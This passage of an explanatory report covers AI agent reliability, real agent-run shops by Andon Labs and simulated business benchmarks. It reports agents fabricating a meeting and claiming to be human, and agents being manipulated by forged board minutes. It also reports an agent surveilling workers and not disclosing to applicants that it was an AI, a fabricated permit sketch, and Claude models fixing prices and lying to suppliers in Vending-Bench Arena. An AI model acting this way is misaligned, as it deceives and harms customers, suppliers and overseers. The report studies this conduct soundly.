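The corrected models predict higher success rates on very long tasks and lower ones on short tasks, so their 99% horizons are shorter. But the figures in the 99% column are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon depends on the choice of curve. METR pointed out in January 2026 that getting better at hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve's two parameters can't fit both ends separately. When Barry tested the curves on tasks left out of the fit, the Weibull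 and most of the logistic versions predicted results about equally well.

The average risk of failure can fall over time even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task, because some tasks are beyond a given model and others are well within its reach. Runs that are still going after several hours are mostly on the manageable tasks. METR's data support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while METR's usual assumption of independent attempts implied about 60%.

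This limits how much an owner can gain by rerunning a failed agent. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern of always succeeding on a third of tasks, always failing on another third and having mixed results on the rest, the figure is 62.5%, assuming each attempt at a mixed task has an even chance.

### Can agents repair their own mistakes?

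The 37% calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. If an agent notices and fixes half of its errors, it completes 100 steps at a 1% error rate about 61% of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Fixing errors can therefore improve reliability as much as avoiding them.

Agents got better at abandoning actions that don't work between 2023 and late 2024. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. Because o1 succeeded at more tasks, its failures came from harder ones, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

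Experiments that isolate the effect of earlier errors have had mixed results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites one that gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task. Models that answered directly made more errors per step once they had already made some, so assuming a constant risk of error would be too optimistic for them. The Chinese model Qwen3, when it reasoned before each answer, was still about as accurate at the hundredth turn. The same review notes that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil a correct answer. Whether reconsidering helps depends largely on whether the agent receives trustworthy feedback, such as a failed test, or must rely on its own judgment.

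METR's time horizons already account for mistakes an agent fixes during a run, so extending them to allow for self-correction would count it twice. But they don't measure how much an agent's success depended on clear error messages, which it wouldn't get when handling a customer's vague complaint.

### Eleven days on one theorem

Mathematical formalisation provides about the best feedback available, because it means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to test whether Claude could make progress on formalising the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a small team started the run in early August 2026. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The later run with 999 helpers took little more than a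 day.

According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped to build (DAPLab, 2026). The platform holds all the statements in a single tree and tracks which depend on which, so agents can work on different branches in parallel.

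The run would almost certainly have failed if errors had accumulated. Even at 99.99% reliability per theorem, the chance of getting all 29,500 right is about 5%. But Lean rejects a faulty proof, and an agent can then try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and the agents make up to 20 attempts per theorem, the chance of proving all 29,500 is about 97%. Real attempts are less independent, as METR's data show, though an agent that keeps failing can also look for another route to the goal. With a reliable checker, many errors use up extra time and computing but don't make the final result unsound.

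The Fermat run doesn't mean that agents have a time horizon of 11 days. METR would count 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Much of the Fermat project could be divided this way, though it also required finding a set of statements that led to the theorem, which the agents did. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, praised the result as robust enough for others to build on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also thinks we learn from it only what formalisation can now do, and nothing about mathematics itself.

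Software can offer a similar check. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor, a demanding test that needs no human judge.

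### Paid work

Most clients can't supply a program to grade the work they commission. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects span architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and other fields. The agent receives the whole project, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the 240 projects at over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each on average.

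The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in autumn 2025. The Decoder reported these scores about eight months later:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous leader) | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | about 39 |

A sixfold rise in eight months is fast, and models newer than Fable 5 have come out since. Some of the rise came from better scaffolds, the software around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the three newest models tested had stronger ones. Even so, Fable 5 failed to match the professional on five projects out of six.

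On the logistic curve for METR's tasks in the earlier table, an agent with a 12-hour horizon, like Opus 4.6, should complete about 35% of 25-hour software tasks. Opus 4.6 completed about 4% of freelance projects averaging 25 hours. Length can't explain this gap. Many of the projects involve 3D models, drawings or video, which language models handle less well than code, and a client's standard is harder to meet than a scoring program's. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the projects are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean agents could do a whole job. A freelancer also has to work out what the client wants, and someone running a business has to decide which projects are worth doing.

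METR found a similar weakness within AI research in its November update. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is harder to train models for such work by reinforcement learning, which may be why their coding has improved faster than their judgement.

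### The case against the metric, and METR's reply

Some critics think the chart mostly reflects what AI companies choose to train on. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the blogger shash42 pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, both areas OpenAI openly targets. A developer could train a model on similar problems so that it passed one or two more of the 14, which would noticeably lengthen its horizon without improving it much at anything else. METR's larger set reduced the influence of any single task, but it covers largely the same subjects.

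*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times longer than Google's. The longer figures come from forecasters, not METR, who used a different index of AI capability to estimate horizons for newer models, so part of the gap may be due to errors in their estimates.

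METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as "much 'cleaner'" than real work and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of 33 is well within that range. The people whose times set its task lengths were also new to each problem, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. By that ratio, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

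The harder dispute is over how fast agents are improving. METR defends the trend by arguing that agents do worse on messy tasks but have been improving on them about as quickly. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found similar trends in the messier and tidier halves. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to when agents can take over ordinary work. However, Naam's report covers only four months at one company, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests work very unlike METR's tasks, rose sixfold.

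## What happened when AI agents ran real shops?

Running a shop involves work that METR's tasks mostly leave out, such as haggling with customers, coping with late deliveries and making decisions when nobody has defined in advance what a good one looks like. Nearly all the public evidence about agents running physical businesses comes from trials by Andon Labs, a startup founded in late 2023 by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund. It has put agents in charge of vending machines, a gift shop and a café. The vending machines in Anthropic's offices eventually made money in most weeks, but the gift shop and the café have not made a profit.

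### Project Vend, phase one

The first trial ran for about a month in spring 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Its manager was an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the prompt told the model that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

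Claudius sold to real customers for real money. It chose the stock, set prices in the checkout system, searched the web, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also had an email tool, but its messages only reached Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without Claudius's knowledge, posed as the wholesaler.

Claudius was good at finding products. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly located two suppliers. Anthropic's staff almost immediately asked for dangerous goods too, and it refused. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Another employee's joke about tungsten cubes started a craze for them, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.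 The shop's steepest loss came from a large batch of cubes that it then offered for less than it had paid. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send their payments to an account that it had made up.

Claudius constantly lost money on discounts. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. Its quick return to offering discounts also suggests a memory problem.

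On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When an actual employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service, and overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius responded with several emails to Anthropic's security team.

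It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting, which also never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that, the agent stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. One possible factor is that Claudius had been deceived about parts of its set-up. For example, it had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

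### What phase two changed

Anthropic and Andon Labs kept the business going with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They added a second machine in San Francisco and opened sites in New York and London. By the end of this second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's report *Project Vend* (2025).

Some of the new tools were standard for a shop. Claudius could now see what each item in stock had cost, track customers and orders in a database, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still wasn't allowed to pay for anything itself, so that a person would check every purchase.

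Claudius also had to report to a chief executive, Seymour Cash, a second agent running on the same model. Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Suppose an item costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. A 25% discount still leaves a profit of $3, whereas a full refund to a customer who keeps the item loses $12, which wipes out the profit on four discounted sales. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

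Procedures helped more. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic then instructed it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes became realistic.

The likely reason is that looking something up gives the model a fact it didn't have, such as the wholesale price, when it needs it. A second copy of the same model adds little new information. Anthropic noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. AutoGPT's self-criticism had the same weakness. Another new agent, Clothius, was more useful because it had a separate job, making T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes, helped by a laser etching machine that Andon Labs had bought.

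This is Anthropic's judgement of what worked, not a controlled comparison. The models, tools and prompts all changed over the same months, and customers had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

People also had to correct some of the agents' decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound before another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted and announced that a staff member called Mihir had become the actual head of the business, which the people running the project had to reverse.

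### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic's employees had largely lost interest in tricking Claudius, so in mid-November 2025 the company lent a machine to *The Wall Street Journal*. The columnist Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, stocked it by hand and logged its contents. Payment was on the honor system, backed by a security camera.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, as in phase one. It enforced its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day on which everything was free. A colleague then invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to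 zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The new version refused price cuts for a while. Long then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed these on to Cash, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

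Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent had lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. That could well explain how 140 messages wore down the first version. It explains the forged minutes less convincingly, because even an agent that remembered all its instructions would have had no way to find out who was on the board. The checkout also accepted a price of zero, so the shop's margins depended entirely on what people could talk the two models into. A minimum price in the checkout software would have applied whatever the journalists wrote.

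Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones the company's customers use. He also regarded the result as progress, since earlier models would have done far worse. The newsroom had set out to break the shop, so the trial is weak evidence of how Claudius would have done with ordinary customers. But any shop that lets the public negotiate with its manager will attract a few people who try to break it, as Long did.

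### Andon Market

Andon Labs moved on to a full shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease on Union Street in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that, when asked how long this would take, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

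Luna had much wider powers than Claudius. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. The shop sells candles, prints, games and books, including *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's account of the dangers of advanced AI. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone.

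Luna was better at setting up the shop than at running it day to day. SFist (2026) reported that it got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work. It gave one customer a sweatshirt worth about $70 because he might make a video about the shop, but refused when an NBC News reporter asked for a similar favour. This suggests that it could turn down a discount, which Claudius rarely did.

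Job applicants didn't always know that their interviewer was an AI. One staff member told the newsletter Sources, for *What happens when AI runs a store*, that her phone interview went smoothly but Luna only revealed it was an AI towards the end, which she found jarring. Andon Labs has acknowledged that Luna disclosed this when asked but "didn't always lead with it", according to Good Morning America.

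Trading has been poor. A reporter from the local news site SFGate found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon in September 2026. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter as saying that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. That left no revenue for stock, wages or rent. Part of the $40,000 paid for fitting out and stocking the shop, so it isn't a measure of monthly losses.

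Andon Labs is responsible for some of this, because it makes customers order from Luna by telephone even though a clerk is standing at the counter. When the SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna answered that the shop didn't sell lollipops. According to Sources, the system doesn't need the call, but Andon Labs requires it because it wants people to experience buying from an AI. That makes sense for an exhibition, but it probably reduces the shop's sales.

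### The dismissal of August 2026

On 13 August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In the logs, Luna appears more hesitant than headlines about an AI firing a human suggested. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Before the dismissal, it had only given the worker warnings and extra training, although the lateness sometimes left the shop closed for hours.

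Andon's staff eventually stepped in, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed this before it took effect. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, felt that the humans had led the agent to its decision. That is a fair reading, because asking whether someone is still a good fit suggests that they aren't. It's impossible to know whether Luna would have acted unprompted.

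The employee had also gone to buy snacks on the company card after Luna approved the trip and then cancelled it. On another occasion, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was minding the shop. After the dismissal, Luna was too quick to recommend a replacement, who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview, though in April it had turned down an applicant for having no retail experience.

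Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the case didn't show that AI managers are more ruthless than human ones. He worries more about later models, which he says developers are increasingly training to pursue goals ruthlessly. This one dismissal can't show whether later models will manage people more harshly, but it does show an agent failing to enforce a rule because it had forgotten writing it.

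### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the shop. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) gives the start date as 18 April. The manager, an agent called Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. It sets the menu, handles the finances, deals with suppliers and hires staff, while baristas make the coffee and get instructions over Slack.

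Here too the preparations went well. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it ordered supplies badly, buying 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

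*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of it. That would explain repeated orders of napkins, but not the eggs, which were a mistake the first time.

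The café attracted attention at first, with 50 to 80 visitors a day, according to an AFP report carried by Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* It took in $5,700 in its first few weeks, but by then it had spent more than $16,000 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Andon's staff hoped the heavy spending reflected one-off setup costs.

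By November, curiosity about the AI-run café in Stockholm had worn off. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the model was at least as much as the revenue.

Cheaper models wouldn't save the café. If the first $5,700 came in over about 18 days, the café took roughly $317 a day, or $4 to $6.30 per visitor. Ten sales of that size bring in at most $63, which is almost certainly less than a barista earns in a day. The café's main problem in November was a lack of customers, which wasn't clear from the early figures because so many people had come to see the AI.

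### Who employs the staff, and what people still do

Luna chose the workers at Andon Market, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company has stated that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", Fortune (2026) reports. It is less clear who is named as the employer in the Stockholm contracts, but Andon Labs kept control over pay there too. Hanna Petersson told AFP that Mona had set a good salary and that the company would have intervened if Mona hadn't.

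A guaranteed salary doesn't protect staff from every problem. A barista told AFP that Mona sends messages at all hours of the night, forgets his requests for holiday and regularly asks him to pay for purchases with his own money.

People do all the physical work in both places, and some of the managing. Felix Carson, a clerk at Andon Market, told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described Luna as an AI with a checklist. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. Carson sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back room because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Even so, Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

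Luna and Mona make most operating decisions and assign work to staff, which is more than Claudius did. But Andon Labs chose the businesses, supplied the money, employs the San Francisco staff and reviewed the one decision there that could have led to somebody losing their job. By the distinctions in the first section, Lukas Petersson therefore goes too far when he describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

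### Are there other agent-run businesses?

Credible accounts of other firms run largely by agents are scarce. Andon Labs has vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but there is much less public information about their performance. In September 2026, Andon announced Pion, a product based on the software behind its own shops, which it describes as an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously". Pion is a research preview with a waiting list. Andon apparently expects demand for such agents, but the announcement isn't evidence that any customer's company runs that way.

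A report of an agent-run company would count as evidence only if it included accounts showing the profit after model costs and wages, and a record of how often people stepped in. Andon Market partly meets this standard because screens in the shop show its sales to the dollar. The figures show that the business is failing.

Less is recorded about how much humans helped. When people on the forum Hacker News called the shop a stunt, and one asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's, Luna replied on the shop's website. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* says that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults "the Board" about broken tools or strategic questions. This may be accurate, but it is the agent's own account of its independence, and Claudius once confidently described a meeting with security that had never happened.

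### Experiment or marketing?

Barmann described Andon Market as having no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it. Andon does benefit from the attention. Its main business is testing models for AI developers before release, often with Vending-Bench, its simulated vending business, and it now also sells Pion. *Andon Labs*, a profile by its investor Y Combinator, advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

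Lukas Petersson told Good Morning America that the founders want to show what current models can do and to measure failures that developers could fix in later ones. The founders don't claim that the shop is a sensible way to run a retail business. Petersson told Sources that most people still think of AI as chatbots, and that he wanted to be able to point to a real-world example of something more. Publicity is therefore part of the shop's purpose, and its success as publicity doesn't mean it is useless as research.

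The stronger criticism is that the trials are badly designed to test whether an AI can run a shop at a profit, which is what most people want to know. The SFGate reporter made a version of this point. Andon Market and the café each have one agent, one location and no comparable shop with a human manager. Many new shops lose money, and Andon Market makes its customers buy over the phone. Visitors curious about the AI inflate early sales, and staff who step in when things go wrong make the agent look more competent than it is. The trading figures show both businesses are doing badly, but not how much of that is the agents' fault.

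The trials have been better at revealing failures nobody had thought to test for. A simulation contains only the situations its designers put in it, and they probably wouldn't have included forged board minutes, an onion contract or a manager who forgets the staff handbook. Some of these discoveries led to fixes. After phase one, Anthropic made Claudius look up costs before quoting a price, and the shop stopped losing money on most of its sales. But poor memory has appeared in every trial since 2025, with models from two developers.

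Nearly all of these were failures at the task or cases of people manipulating the agent. In a few, the agent seems to have reached its goal by means nobody had authorised. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes Luna's conduct as an incident because Luna made false statements about its own actions and surveilled workers. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics* reports that Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. Mona may not have known that a sketch needed to be accurate, or it may have produced whatever would complete the form.

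Simon Willison, the programmer who wrote about the eggs, objected that these experiments affect people who never agreed to take part, and the permit application is also the best example of this. Anthropic's employees and the *Journal*'s reporters had agreed, but the police officers who had to deal with the sketch and the suppliers who had to handle Mona's mistaken orders had not. Andon Labs could prevent much of this by having a person check what its agents send to outsiders, but the agents would then be less autonomous, and the company would learn less about what they do unsupervised.

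## How do agents behave when they run simulated companies?

In a simulated company, the suppliers and customers are software, so an agent's mistakes don't waste outsiders' time or money. Researchers can also run the same business repeatedly with different models, which they can't do with a real shop. Andon Labs also made the best-known simulation, Vending-Bench. The top scores have risen quickly, but many agents lied to suppliers, and some fixed prices with competitors.

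### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, the agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, orders stock, moves deliveries from a storage room to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and up to 100 million tokens, far more than a context window holds, so the agent has to rely on summaries and notes.

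Andon Labs based several of the difficulties on its experience with real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to supply something worse than they promised, and even honest suppliers charge as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The prompt states that the agent can expect no help and will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. The score is that balance, averaged over five runs.

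### How the scores have risen

The original Vending-Bench, from 2025, mostly showed how quickly agents failed. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in the earlier benchmark fell into loops and rarely recovered, and that some invented facts or made legal threats. Andon Labs changed the scoring for the second version, so the dollar figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

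On Vending-Bench 2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500, according to Futurism, and Claude Opus 4.6 overtook it in early 2026 with about $8,000. Opus 4.7 then reached $10,937, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs' trend line through the record-setting models rises by $822 a month. The gains from one model to the next are less certain. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $2,100 and $1,200 for their scores.

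Newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, in the six runs that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes, and Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the balance of the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, though this is a calculation and not the result of a person playing the game.

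Running GPT-6 Astra for the simulated year cost $810 in fees, while GPT-6 Sol made slightly less profit and cost $104 to run. Either fee would be a small expense for the simulated business, which has a steady stream of customers, unlike the Stockholm café.

### Why agents do worse in other simulations

YC-Bench gives an agent $200,000 and a startup with a fixed staff. The agent chooses which contracts to accept, assigns employees to them and pays a wage bill that grows with every contract completed. About a third of the clients are traps. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the simulation adds so much work that the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the promised fee. The agent has to work out from its failures which clients to avoid, and write this down because the prompt contains only the last 20 turns.

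In a study by He and colleagues, 12 models each ran a simulated company three times. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5 reliably ended above their starting capital, with more than $1 million each on average. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven lost money. Using the notes was the best predictor of success, yet in two-thirds of the runs the agent never recorded a list of clients to avoid. Half the models accepted contracts from the trap clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. The successful models concentrated on one or two good clients early, which reduced the work on later contracts by up to half.

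*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan in cash and one shared warehouse. It modeled demand on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. Restocking required a visit, which cost 35 yuan per machine per day. Visiting every machine on every working day would cost about 90,000 yuan, more than twice the starting cash, but an agent that visited too rarely would lose sales to empty shelves. Four of the five agents finished behind a simple program that restocked by fixed rules.

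These results differ partly because the researchers compared the agents with different things. Andon Labs' leaderboard ranks models against one another, so it doesn't show how close a simple program would come to turning $500 into $11,000 in the same market. Simple programs have often done well when researchers have included them. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule-based program earned more from running a coffee roaster than three of eight models did.

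The work is also different. Good formulas already exist for restocking. If a machine sells ten bottles a day and the next visit is five days away, it needs 50 bottles plus extra for busy days. A program can apply that rule reliably to 20 machines every day. Vending-Bench 2 depends more on finding suppliers and haggling with them, which is harder to reduce to a formula and which language models do relatively well. Its feedback is also faster. He and colleagues point out that a badly chosen price in Vending-Bench affects the next day's sales, while the effects of a bad decision in their startup may take much longer to appear.

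Results also depend on which models are tested. YC-Bench dates from April 2026, and later models would probably do better on it. AutoVend included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but not larger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show that the best agents lose to a stocking rule. Shi and colleagues list similar simulations of a supermarket and of online stores, each with its own costs and scoring.

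### Cartels and invented quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, so the agents have strong reasons both to agree on prices and to break the agreement.

Suppose two machines share 40 customers a day and a can of soda costs $1 wholesale. If both charge $2.50, each sells 20 cans and earns $30. If one drops its price to $2.25, it sells all 40 and earns $50, while the other earns nothing. If they keep undercutting each other until both charge $1.25, each earns $5. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, such as both charging $2.50, are illegal in the United States, whether or not the parties keep to them.

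In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals to fix prices at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to the fan site Claude World. It also got a 40% discount after telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was buying from others. Futurism reports that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers, and TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that it avoided paying refunds.

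Opus 4.7 did many of the same things and still lost an Arena match in April to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That report relied on a post by Sam Altman, who is not a neutral source because he is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5. However, Andon Labs later confirmed that the rival prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real.

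### Did better conduct cost Opus 4.8 its profits?

Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, behaved better than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no lies to suppliers and no attempts to control competitors. The model still fixed prices, but less often. It also made much less money than Opus 4.7, which suggests that honesty reduced its earnings.

Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its vending machine nearly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Anthropic had separately found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection. That weakness is related to falling for fraud, because in both cases an agent believes text that it shouldn't.

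Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because it reasoned too much. At the highest reasoning setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled up and the scaffold summarised the history more than twice as often. On a lower setting, Opus 4.8 remembered more and did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. Its honesty may also have hurt it in negotiations with suppliers. Opus 4.7 talked them down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and lying about rival offers may have helped.

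### Fable 5 and Opus 5

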